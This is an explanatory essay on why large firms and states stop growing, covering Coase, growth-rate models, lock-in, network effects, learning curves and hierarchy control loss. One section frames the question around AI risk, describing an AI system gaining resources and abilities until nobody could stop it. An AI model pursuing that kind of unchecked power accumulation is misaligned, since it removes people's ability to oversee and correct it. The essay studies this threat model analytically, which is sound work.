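# Does power beget power without limit? Why large organisations gain and lose ground, and whether the same limits would hold for AI

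## What it would mean for power to grow without limit

Power, in the broad sense that covers companies, armies and governments, is control over resources that the holder can use to get more resources. These may be money, people, territory, influence or computing hardware. A company can spend its profits on a second factory, and a king can use taxes to raise a larger army and conquer land with more people to tax. If nothing interfered, whoever got ahead first should own everything by now, but the world has nearly two hundred states and many millions of firms, and some companies that looked unbeatable a generation ago have shrunk or closed.

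The puzzle is an old one in economics. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) argued that firms exist because organising work internally often costs less than buying each piece of it on the market, and then asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. The economist Robin Hanson later raised a similar question in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI might gain power. *Why no total winner*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, paraphrases Hanson's question from memory: if power leads to more power, why has the largest business not already absorbed the others, and why does no single state rule the world?

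### Why size should help, and why it might not

The case for unlimited growth rests largely on economies of scale, which means that cost per unit falls, or output per unit of input rises, as an organisation grows. A software company writes a program once, so with ten million customers it spends a tenth as much per customer on writing it as it would with one million. Another argument comes from the economist Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes. Knight thought that the prospect of monopoly profit gives a firm a powerful reason to expand without limit, and that competition can survive only if some equally strong force makes firms less efficient as they grow.

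That force might come from diseconomies of scale, the economists' term for costs that rise faster than size. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a tenfold increase in staff means 110 times as many possible conversations. Real firms use managers and departments so that everybody doesn't have to talk to everybody, but those cost money too. The force might also come from the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when people want something different from those they work for and know things their employers or rulers do not. For example, an emperor whose letters take weeks to reach a province has to trust its governor with an army, which the governor may use for his own ends.

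Coase argued that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. As the firm grows, each further transaction may cost more to organise, and the person in charge may make more mistakes about where resources would do most good. Some people may also want more pay to work for a large firm than for a small one. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger by making it cheaper to manage at a distance, unless they cut the cost of using markets by even more.

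Large organisations can also lose to small ones with new ideas. Organisations already established in a market or field are called incumbents, and the newcomers that compete with them, which are usually small at first, are called entrants. Incumbents often change more slowly than their surroundings, a tendency known as organisational inertia. One commenter on the LessWrong post gives three reasons why new ideas so often come from elsewhere. Even the largest company employs only a tiny fraction of the people who might have them, its staff come to think alike, and it tends to suppress ideas that would devalue what it already owns. The commenter thinks the video-rental chain Blockbuster suppressed ideas in this way when it faced Netflix.

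The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) extends the point to whole economies by contrasting Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally controlled electronics centre, with the decentralised experiments of Silicon Valley. The contrast is suggestive, but the two places differed in so many other ways that it cannot show how much of the outcome was due to central control.

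### Size, share and dominance

An organisation can grow in absolute size and still lose share, as a firm does when its sales double while the market triples. It can also gain share by giving up some growth. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of a country that blocks sales of its best technology abroad. The lost income leaves its economy smaller than it might have been, but its future share of world output may be larger because foreigners have less to copy.

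Having more power today also doesn't guarantee having a larger share of it tomorrow. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an AI Impacts article on whether AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace treats the inference from one to the other as questionable and needing its own argument.

Dominance means having grown too powerful for anyone to resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead that permits complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". No fixed share of resources marks this point. A leader with a third of all resources might be impossible to resist if the holders of the rest cannot act together, while a leader with far more might still be resisted. In 1945 the United States had every atomic bomb in existence. The LessWrong post treats this as a decisive advantage that moral norms kept the country from using. A commenter replies that the bombs were few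 and had to be carried by bombers that the Soviets could shoot down. If the commenter is right, even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon on earth did not make the United States dominant.

### A simple rule for growth

A single equation captures much of the disagreement. Let S be the size of an organisation, measured in whatever resource matters, and suppose it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = aS^k$$

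Here $a$ stands for how good the organisation is at turning resources into more resources, and $k$ for how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by $S$ gives the proportional growth rate, $aS^{k-1}$, which falls with size when $k$ is below 1, stays constant when $k$ is 1, and rises with size when $k$ is above 1. Biologists use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) show that the ratio between two rivals widens or narrows according to the difference between their proportional growth rates.

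Suppose two rivals start at 100 and 80, a ratio of 1.25, and grow for 16 periods. The values of a in the table make the leader's initial growth 10% per period in every case, so only the effect of k differs.

| k | a | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 324 | 287 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 495 | 396 | 1.25 | 56% |
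| 1.5 | 0.01 | 2,500 | 989 | 2.53 | 72% |

The figures come from the exact solution, which Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, write out for k other than 1:

$$S(t) = \left[S_0^{1-k} + (1-k)\,at\right]^{1/(1-k)}$$

With k = 0.5 and a = 1, the square root of size rises by half a unit each period. After 16 periods, the leader's square root has risen from 10 to 18, so its size is 324. The follower's has risen from 8.94 to 16.94, so its size is about 287. The gap in size has nearly doubled, from 20 to 37, but the ratio has fallen, so whether the leader is "pulling ahead" depends on which of the two is measured.

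With k = 1.5 and a = 0.01, one divided by the square root of size falls by 0.005 each period. For the leader, it drops from 0.1 to 0.02 as size grows from 100 to 2,500. Four periods later it would reach zero, and the leader's size would be infinite. By then the follower would have grown to about 7,200, ninety times its starting size, but would have almost no share left. Nothing real becomes infinite, so k cannot stay above 1 for ever, and the practical issue is how far ahead the leader gets before k falls.

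So far the rivals have had the same a. A better idea means a higher a, and how much it helps a newcomer depends heavily on k. Suppose a newcomer of size 1 faces an incumbent of size 100.

- At k = 0.5 the entrant needs no better idea to gain ground. With the same a, its proportional growth rate is ten times the incumbent's. A rival's final standing depends on its a alone, and nobody disappears.
- At k = 1 any advantage in a is enough, given time. An entrant that grows at 15% a period catches an incumbent that grows at 10% after about 92 periods.
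- At k = 1.5 the entrant needs an a more than ten times the incumbent's merely to stop falling further behind.

Biologists call these outcomes "survival of everybody" when k is below 1, "survival of the fittest" when it is 1, and "survival of the common" when it is above 1, and Karev and Koonin use the same names. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, describe an extreme example with k = 2, the hypercycle, which is a loop of molecules in which each one helps to copy the next. In their model, once one such loop dominates a population, even a rival with a much higher growth rate can hardly displace it. Unlike molecules, firms hire, lobby and merge, so the model illustrates the arithmetic of growth but is not direct evidence about firms.

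Meszéna and Szathmáry add that being small is an advantage only if each rival's own size slows its growth, a condition that also matters for organisations. If crowding slows all rivals equally, as when a whole industry runs short of engineers, being small gives no advantage and the rival with the higher a wins.

### What the rule leaves out

The most obvious omission is costs that rise with size. A single k can represent the net effect of economies and diseconomies of scale only if their balance never changes, and Coase's argument suggests that it does. Suppose the two rivals with k = 1.5 also lose 0.0005 times S squared each period to coordination and supervision. This loss cancels half of the leader's growth at size 100 and all of it at size 400, where both rivals eventually stop growing. The leader pulling away early on is therefore weak evidence about how the contest will end.

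The rule also applies to a fixed set of competitors. Real incumbents keep facing new entrants, and although most of these fail, a single one with a high enough value of a can change the outcome.

Imitation is also missing. A follower that copies the leader's methods avoids much of the work of discovering them. Forethought points to Japan and China, which for parts of the twentieth century grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. In the worked example with k = 1.5, the follower holds the ratio at 1.25 if copying raises its value of a to 12% above the leader's. If it waits until the ratio reaches 2.5, it needs a value nearly 60% above the leader's, so late imitation may not be enough.

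Finally, other people can resist. States have laws against monopoly, which the LessWrong post gives as one reason why no company has taken over the rest. Rivals can also combine. The forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* cites the wartime alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union, ideological enemies, against Nazi Germany. When k is above 1, merging also speeds growth under the rule. If two followers of size 80 merged their resources at the start, with k = 1.5 and no loss from the merger, their combined size would be about 2,750 after 12 periods, against 625 for the former leader. But alliances can also form around the strongest party. A commenter on *Why no total winner* asks why people would not rather join it, and suspects that the answer is again the principal-agent problem.

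Put together, the rule and its omissions leave four questions for the evidence to answer:

1. Does size raise the growth rate?
2. Do the costs of size rise faster than its benefits?
3. Can newcomers still enter?
4. Can the leader copy, buy or block them?

The answers have to be read together, because an incumbent that grows more slowly than its challengers may still keep its share for decades if it can buy each one while it is small. An incumbent may also lose its lead despite growing faster than all its challengers, if it cannot keep its methods to itself or if a government breaks it up.

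### Why AI researchers ask, and what evidence there is

People who study the risks of AI care about these questions because a capable AI system, or a small group in control of one, might use its abilities to gain resources and those resources to gain further abilities, until nobody could stop it. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. Researchers disagree about whether the limits on large organisations would also hold for AI. *Why no total winner* predicts that regulation, disloyal agents and moral norms would all fail against a highly capable AI, while Grace objects in her AI Impacts article that the usual argument for AI risk "proves too much about corporations".

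The evidence is of very different kinds. Formal models, like the growth rule, show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. Experiments can vary the size of a team while holding the task fixed, so they are the cleanest test of whether coordination takes more effort as teams grow. But their teams are tiny compared with a multinational company, and they usually work together for only hours or weeks.

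Statistics on firms cover many organisations over long periods. They can show how often leading firms lose their position, but they reveal much less about why. Every firm they cover has also operated under a government that could restrain it. Studies of single industries explain the causes better, because researchers can trace an incumbent's decisions as a new competitor emerged. However, researchers tend to choose famous collapses over decades of quiet dominance.

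The historical evidence should include states as well as companies, because states are bigger and no higher authority reliably restrains them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, notes that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. But there have been few great powers, and they rose and fell under very different technologies, which makes it harder to generalise from them.

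The AI industry is the closest case to the one that worries AI researchers, but its leaders and newcomers have competed at scale for only a few years. Arguments and simulations about more advanced AI address the worrying case directly. However, they rely on guesses about quantities that nobody has yet observed, such as how fast AI-run factories could build more factories, and their conclusions can flip when those guesses change.

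## Models in which a lead grows

Under the growth rule, a leader pulls away whenever k is above 1. The rule doesn't explain why k would be above 1, but economists have modelled several mechanisms that could raise it that high. In most of them, an organisation's existing customers help it win more by making its product more useful, lowering its costs or supplying it with data.

### Adoption and lock-in

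In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled a contest between two technologies that improve as more people use them. Economists more often cite his 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose technology A or technology B for good. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. Each person's payoff is the technology's natural value to them plus a bonus for every earlier adopter:

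| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-agent | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters, and natural preference means that $a_R > b_R$ and $b_S > a_S$. An S-agent chooses A once A's lead, $n_A - n_B$, exceeds $(b_S - a_S)/s$. An R-agent chooses B once B's lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$. Until then, each R-agent raises A's lead by one and each S-agent lowers it by one, so the lead moves up and down at random. Once it crosses either threshold, every later agent picks the leading technology, and that technology's lead can only grow. Arthur calls this lock-in.

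Suppose everyone values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 3, and each earlier adopter adds 2. A lead of four is then worth 8, which outweighs the preference of 7. If the first eight people arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R, R, then A has six adopters and B has two. The ninth person is an S-agent, who would get 15 from A and 14 from B, so she takes A even though she prefers B, and so does everyone after her. On average, it takes 16 arrivals for one side to get four ahead. A lead of one gives a technology a 62.5% chance of winning, and a lead of three gives it 87.5%. The order of arrival alone can decide the result, since four R-agents followed by four S-agents lock in A, but the same eight people lock in B if the S-agents come first.

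The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose all adopters have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 8 and gains 3. Everybody picks A, because B would be worth only 8 to the first person to choose it. The hundredth adopter gets 109 from A but would have got 305 from B if the previous 99 had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B. By the hundredth adopter, the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

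Arthur suspects that petrol cars beat steam cars in roughly this way, after one or two petrol designs got briefly ahead in the late 1890s. This is hard to check because nobody knows how good steam cars would have become with the same investment.

In Arthur's model, one technology takes over only if the bonus can grow large enough to outweigh natural preferences. If it topped out at 6 in the first example, it could never outweigh a natural preference of 7, and both technologies would survive. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the technologies, but lock-in gives an organisation power only if it controls what everyone is locked into. The QWERTY keyboard, one of his examples, locked in without making any one typewriter company dominant, because rival companies could build the same keyboard.

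### How long a leader takes to emerge

Arthur's model is one of a family of urn processes. In one such process, each new ball stands for a customer and lands in one of two bins. The probability that it lands in a given bin is proportional to $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of balls already there. If the bins hold 60 and 40 balls, the fuller one gets the next ball with probability 55% when p is 0.5, 60% when p is 1, and 69% when p is 2. The exponent p plays the same role as k in the growth rule. When p is below 1, the shares even out, and when it is above 1, one bin eventually gets every new ball.

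Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, worked out how fast this happens when p is above 1. If one bin holds 52% of a large number of balls, it will very probably never fall back to 51%. But a clear leader may take a very long time to appear. The chance that the losing bin collects more than n balls shrinks only in proportion to $n^{1-p}$, so when p is 1.5, the losing bin is still a tenth as likely to pass a total a hundred times larger. The coexistence of two strong rivals for decades is therefore weaker evidence against a feedback loop than it seems.

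A lasting lead doesn't prove there is a loop either. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes a range of p, from just above 0.5 up to 1, in which one bin ends up permanently ahead but never gains a monopoly. When p is below 1, the leading bin's share drifts back towards half.

Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews a more general version, in which the chance that the next customer buys A can be almost any function π(x) of A's current share x. After n customers, the expected change in that share is

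$$\frac{\pi(x)-x}{n+1}$$

Product A's market share, x, settles where π(x), the probability that the next customer buys A, crosses from above x to below it. In a simple form of Arthur's theory, each new customer asks three earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority, so π(x) = 3x² − 2x³. At a share of 60%, the next customer buys A with probability 64.8%. This raises A's expected share by 0.44 percentage points if there have been ten customers, but by only about 0.005 points if there have been a thousand, which is why early customers matter so much. In this model, one product almost surely ends up with the whole market.

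This effect is much weaker when some customers don't copy others. If a fifth of customers choose by coin toss instead, the same formula puts the leader's final share at about 85%. If a third or more do, the market splits evenly. Real markets seem closer to these milder cases. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that monopoly is usually weaker in reality than in the urn model, and that real markets often have more than one very large player.

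### Network effects

A product has a network effect when each user gets more from it as others join. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the idea in economic history, gives railway gauges as an example. A railway gains more from a gauge when more of the lines it connects to use it.

Suppose 101 people use an incumbent's product, which is worth 10 on its own plus 0.1 for each other user, so each of them gets 20. An entrant offers a product worth 15 on its own, with the same network bonus. Everyone would get 25 if they all moved, but the first person to move would get only 15, so users stay with the incumbent because each expects the others to stay. Arthur thinks such expectations can be self-fulfilling even when people have very little reason for them.

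This protection has limits. Once 26 users have moved, each of the others does better by following, so an entrant that can afford to pay the first 26 to switch can take the whole market. The bonus also stops growing when everyone who might join has joined, and it favours no single product if rival products can connect to each other, as railways with the same gauge can.

### Learning curves

A firm's unit costs often fall as it makes more of a product. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% each time a firm's total output doubles, and a leader has made 1,000 units and a follower 250. The leader's unit cost is then 36% lower than the follower's. If each makes another 1,000 units, the gap shrinks to 14%. If only the leader does, it grows to 49%. The leader needs 80% of new sales to keep its 36% advantage, and more than that to widen it.

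*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that compete on price and whose costs fall as they gain experience from each sale. A sale is worth more than its immediate profit because it lowers the seller's future costs and keeps the rival's high. Cabral and Riordan call it "increasing dominance" when the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and "increasing increasing dominance" when that likelihood also rises with the size of its lead.

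Cabral and Riordan found conditions under which both forms hold, but also examples in which neither does, even though a firm in those examples has learned everything after just two sales. Where the stronger form holds, the possibility of learning benefits society but leaves the firms worse off, because they in effect spend the rewards of leadership on price cuts to win it. A leader may still recover some of that money by driving its rival out. When they added fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market, the model produced a form of predatory pricing.

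The loop weakens as the leader reaches the bottom of its learning curve, because a follower that survives can still improve. It also weakens if knowledge leaks between the firms. If each firm immediately gained all of the other's experience, both firms' costs would depend on the industry's total output, and there would be no gap. In the models of the economists Jovanovic and MacDonald, a technology gap leads the follower to put effort into imitation, so a larger lead can attract more copying.

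### Learning from users' data

A map service that learns from its drivers' journeys has a similar loop, except that experience makes the product better instead of cheaper. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an incumbent I and an entrant E that compete on price for the same customers in every period. Firm i's product is worth $s_i + f_i(N_i)$, where $s_i$ is its value without any data, $N_i$ is the number of periods in which the firm has already served customers, and $f_i$ is what it has learned from them. The entrant wins if and only if $s_E - s_I$ is at least

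$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^j\left[f_I(N_I+j)-f_E(N_E+j)\right]$$

The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the firms value the next period relative to this one. Each f levels off once more data no longer helps. The formula compares a future in which the incumbent serves everyone from now on with one in which the entrant does.

Suppose data adds 1 to a product's value in each period, up to a maximum of 10. The incumbent has reached the maximum and the entrant has no data.

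- With δ at 0.9, the entrant's basic product has to be better by only 4.1, because the entrant can sell at a loss now and recover the money once it has learned.
- With δ at 0.5, later profits count for less and the entrant needs an advantage of 9.0.
- If both products have to be free, the entrant can't subsidise anyone and needs the full 10.
- With δ at 0.9 again, if data stops helping after five periods instead of ten, an advantage of 1.3 is enough.
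- If the entrant gets twice as much out of each period's data, up to 20, it wins even with a basic product that is 1.7 worse.

A large stock of data can be a strong barrier to entry or almost none, depending on how quickly its value runs out and how well an entrant can use the data it collects. Forcing the incumbent to share its data helps the entrant catch up, but Hagiu and Wright show that it can also hurt consumers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to offer low prices in the meantime.

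Hagiu and Wright also separate learning across users, as with traffic predictions, from learning about one user, as with a thermostat that adapts to its owner. The condition for the entrant to win is the same in both cases. When a product learns in both ways, however, it has a true network effect even if it is free and anyone can switch. Users who expect to stay with a product once it has adapted to them want to choose the one that other people will also be improving. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this. In their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, though, they consider network effects from data generally weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

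### Whether the leader invests more

A follower can also respond to a lead by trying harder, and then much depends on which of the two invests more. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms whose relative position shifts, partly by chance, according to how much effort each makes. They found several effects, one of which is that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' joint payoff. Some invented profits show why:

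| Size of lead | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

When the lead is 1, the leader would gain 4 by extending it to 2, while the follower would lose only 2, so the leader has more at stake and should try harder. When the lead is 2, the leader would gain 0.5 from another step and the follower would lose 1, so the follower should resist harder. In this example, the lead grows until the leader has taken most of what is available. The same comparison of stakes can lead an incumbent to invest in a new technology to keep an entrant from getting it first, which is called pre-emption.

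Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, looked for general conditions under which the leader invests at least as much as its followers. Let $Y_i$ be firm i's current position, such as how far it has cut its costs, and $a_i$ its new investment. Let $\pi^i$ be its profit before paying for the investment and k the cost of investing. The conditions, which apply to every firm i and every rival j, are

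$$\pi^i_{a_i a_j}\le 0,\qquad \pi^i_{a_i Y_j}\le 0,\qquad \pi^i_{a_i Y_i}\ge k_{a_i Y_i}$$

The subscripts show how the return to a bit more investment changes when something else changes. In words:

- The more a rival invests, the less a firm gains from investing more itself.
- The stronger a rival's position, the less a firm gains from investing more.
- The stronger a firm's own position, the more it gains from further investment, by at least enough to cover any rise in the cost of investing.

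Many standard models of competition meet these conditions, mainly because the same saving per unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units. A process that saves a dollar per unit is worth a million dollars a year to a firm that sells a million units, and $100,000 to one that sells 100,000. The result also requires that the firms differ only in their positions, and that they either look no further than the current period or fix their investment plans in advance.

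The third condition fails if further progress costs the leader much more, perhaps because it has already made the easy improvements. It can also fail when a radically new technology makes old experience useless. If any firm can reach a position of 90 by adopting the technology at the same price, a leader at 80 gains ten points and a follower at 50 gains forty.

Existing customers can also discourage a leader from competing for new ones. Athey and Schmutzler discuss a model by Beggs and Klemperer in which customers find it costly to switch suppliers. A firm with 1,000 loyal customers gives up $1,000 if it cuts its price by a dollar to attract newcomers, while a firm with 100 gives up only $100. The smaller firm therefore charges less and gains ground.

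A far-sighted firm invests partly to influence what its rivals do later. With three firms this can backfire, because discouraging one rival may encourage the other. The proof for far-sighted firms that can revise their plans covers only two firms and needs strong assumptions about their profits. Athey and Schmutzler conclude that the leader can lose its advantage if firms are far-sighted enough.

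A leader that always invests more than its follower can still lose share if its sales grow by more units but by a smaller percentage. Advantages can also wear out. Suppose a leader starts at 100 and a follower at 50, and each period both lose half of their position, then the leader adds 20 and the follower adds 19. Over time they approach 40 and 38, although the leader invests more every period. When the results of investment are uncertain, a follower may also get ahead by luck, and it then has the stronger incentive to invest.

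### Why the models cannot settle the question

The models show the conditions under which each loop can occur, but the loop's strength is an assumption, and a small change in it can reverse the outcome. In the two-bin urn, a bin's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to its number of balls raised to the power p. With 60 and 40 balls, the fuller bin's chance is 59% if p is 0.9 and 61% if p is 1.1. A market with the lower p ends in equal shares and one with the higher p ends in monopoly, but it would take thousands of observed choices to tell them apart.

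## Models in which size becomes a handicap

The loops in the previous section make growth easier for whoever is ahead. The leader keeps gaining ground unless something else gets harder as it grows, and economists first looked for that difficulty in management.

### Where a firm stops

Coase began with the costs of using a market. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many such contracts with one, because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer can't say in advance exactly what he will need, which happens more often with labour than with goods.

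Suppose each transaction on the market costs $5, while organising the nth transaction inside the firm costs n cents. The firm organises 500 transactions itself and leaves the rest to the market. If better management technology halves the internal cost, the firm grows to 1,000 transactions. If the same technology also halves the cost of using the market, the firm stays at 500.

Coase expected internal costs to rise because a growing firm takes on activities that are further apart or less alike. The limit on the firm's size has to come from managing everything at once, since a bakery that finds extra bread too hard to organise can start making jam. Coase didn't say how to measure these costs, and Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, notes that later economists have put much of their effort into working that out.

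### What gets lost between layers

A hierarchy of n people needs only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links among them, because everyone except the person at the top has one boss. For a thousand people, that means 999 links instead of 499,500. A hierarchy is also cheap to staff. If each manager supervises ten people, a firm never has more than one manager for every nine production workers, however large it gets. Managers' salaries alone therefore can't stop a firm from growing.

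The drawback is that messages between the top and the bottom pass through more hands. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to pass on stories and pictures in a chain. In one chain, each of 18 people redrew the previous person's picture, and what started as an owl ended as a cat. The economist Oliver Williamson built a model of firm size on this effect in 1967, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. In a firm with n levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

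$$A = a^{\,n-1}$$

If each handoff preserves 90% of an order, six handoffs leave 53% of it; at 99%, they leave 94%. Information is lost similarly as it travels up, so the orders are also less suitable to begin with. Williamson expected some loss even when everyone wants the same thing, and more when they don't.

To see how this limits size, suppose each manager supervises ten people and everyone is paid a wage of 1. A production worker adds 2 in value if the top manager's intentions reach the worker intact, and proportionally less if part of them is lost.

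| Handoffs | Staff | Profit if a = 0.90 | Profit if a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,111 | 347 | 830 |
| 4 | 11,111 | 2,011 | 8,101 |
| 5 | 111,111 | 6,987 | 79,087 |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | −48,229 | 771,849 |

With 90% accuracy, the firm's profit peaks at about 111,000 staff, and adding one more layer turns it into a loss. With 99% accuracy, each extra layer raises profit until the firm runs out of people to hire. Whether there is a practical limit therefore depends on accuracy, which is hard to measure and might be very different for an organisation made of AI systems.

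The model also gives a value for k in the growth rule. When a is 0.90, output is proportional to the number of production workers raised to the power 0.954. If the firm spends a fixed share of its output on expansion, k is 0.954, only slightly below 1. Economies of scale that raised output per worker by 11% with every tenfold increase in size would cancel the handicap.

A firm can cut layers by giving each manager more subordinates, but then each subordinate gets less attention. Two handoffs that each keep 90% of the message preserve 81% of what the top manager intended, while three that each keep 95% preserve 86%, so the taller hierarchy can work better.

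Other economists have disputed whether control loss limits size at all. Marris and Mueller built a model in which monitoring corrects errors and firms can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Calvo and Wellisz found no limit if employees can't tell when their supervisors are checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both results, arguing against the first that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. But a chief executive can check the copies she receives by reading sales figures, visiting a factory or talking to an angry customer, any of which can reveal an error that the chain of command has passed on.

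Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated one boss and one honest, obedient subordinate. The boss's slightly wrong picture of events leads her to ask slightly wrong questions, and the answers make her picture worse. In eight of the ten runs they show, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions, and in the other two it collapsed when the simulation ran for longer. An earlier version of the model produced no collapses until they assumed that poor questions reduce the quality of answers more than proportionally. Experiments on memory give that assumption some support, but the model is better evidence that such a spiral is possible than that it is inevitable.

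Some data on real firms fit the idea that size can become a handicap. In *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, Canback (2003) analysed 784 large American manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale reduced growth and profitability, while economies of scale increased them. The data cover a single point in time, so they can't show what happened to any one firm as it grew.

### Why a large firm can't just leave its parts alone

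Williamson later decided that his 1967 model had not solved the problem, because it assumes that the top manager runs everything. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) describes an alternative in which a firm buys one of its suppliers, tells the managers to carry on as before, and steps in only when this would raise the total profit. The combined firm could then do everything the two separate firms did, and sometimes more. If this worked once, it should work again, until one firm owned everything.

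Williamson answers that intervention can't stay selective. Suppose the supplier's former owner stays on as its manager and is paid her division's profit. She no longer owns the machines, so she can raise her pay by running them too hard and skipping maintenance. The new owner sets the price at which her division sells to the rest of the firm and decides which costs to charge to the division.

Suppose she could spend 10 on an improvement that would save 30. As an independent supplier, she would gain 20. As a division manager, she expects head office to adjust the accounts so that she keeps only 5 of the 30, so she doesn't make the improvement. Head office may have promised never to do this, but she has no good way to check. A salary would remove the temptation on both sides, but also most of her reward for improving anything. Even companies that reward ideas may pass on only a small share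 of the savings. In 1983 Eastman Kodak paid its employees $3.6 million for suggestions that it expected to save $16 million, which is less than a quarter. An independent supplier can often keep much more of what its improvements save.

Shared ownership also makes it harder to refuse a reasonable request. If an independent supplier adopts a customer's suggestion and it succeeds, the supplier can keep the profit. Inside one firm, the buying division will ask for a share and probably get it. If the project fails, the supplying division will ask for help with the costs. Each decision to share may be fair, but together they weaken the link between what a division does and what it earns.

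This explanation works best when the supplier's manager used to own the business. Many suppliers already have salaried managers and scattered shareholders before a merger, so the merger destroys fewer incentives. In such cases, Williamson points to office politics, since managers who smooth over conflicts may win promotion ahead of those who drive a hard bargain. He considers these costs more speculative and probably smaller. He adds that managers tend to overestimate how much complexity they can handle, which would lead them to intervene too often even with good intentions.

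Later economists modelled the problem formally. In the models that Crémer reviews, the owner still has choices to make after signing the contract. In Riordan's model, the owner manipulates the performance figures to avoid paying a large bonus. In Grossman and Hart's, ownership of the assets decides who has the stronger position in later bargaining, which affects how much effort each side makes beforehand. In both, the owner's power to act later changes what others do now, so an instruction to behave as if the merger had never happened doesn't work.

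The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon ran into a similar problem when it experimented with a very flat organisation. According to the management scholar Nicolai Foss, in *More on Selective Intervention*, managers' interventions made the experiment hard to sustain. His later work with game theory suggests that a well-behaved head office has to pass up some interventions that would have created value. If so, a large firm can copy small ones only by giving up some of the benefits of its size.

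Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, does not accept Williamson's explanation and favours an argument that Ludwig von Mises originally made about socialist planning. A carmaker that produces its own steel can compare its costs with the market price. If one firm owned every steel mill and every user of steel, steel would have no market price, and the firm would find it much harder to tell whether it was wasting steel. This problem would hardly restrain a large firm that still has outside suppliers, but it would grow more serious as a firm came closer to absorbing the whole economy.

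### Whether an incumbent wants the next invention

Suppose an incumbent has a monopoly, and somebody could invent a cheaper way to make its product. The annual profits would be:

| Who owns the invention | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The incumbent | 130 | 0 |
| The entrant | 40 | 60 |

An incumbent that already earns 100 would gain only 30 from the invention if no entrant could get it. An outsider has no existing profits to lose, so it would gain 60. The outsider would therefore spend 50 on the research, while the incumbent would not. This is the replacement effect, from Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

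Arrow's result is limited to new ways of making an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the invention is a new product, because it can keep selling the old one too. In one version of the model, this happens whenever the new product is better than the old one.

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a threat of entry changes the comparison. If an entrant will get the invention unless the incumbent does, the incumbent chooses between earning 130 and earning 40, so the invention is worth 90 to it and still only 60 to the entrant. It is worth more to the incumbent because competition lowers total profit from 130 to 100. The incumbent would invest even if the research cost it 80 and cost the entrant only 50. This is called pre-emption, and it follows the same logic of joint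 profits as the contest between a leader and a follower in the previous section.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this argument assumes nobody can sell a patent. If owners can sell, the better inventor always wins the race. In the example, the entrant could do the research for 50 and sell the patent to the incumbent for 70, which is less than the 80 the incumbent would spend on its own research. The incumbent then keeps its monopoly without inventing anything, unless a competition authority blocks the sale.

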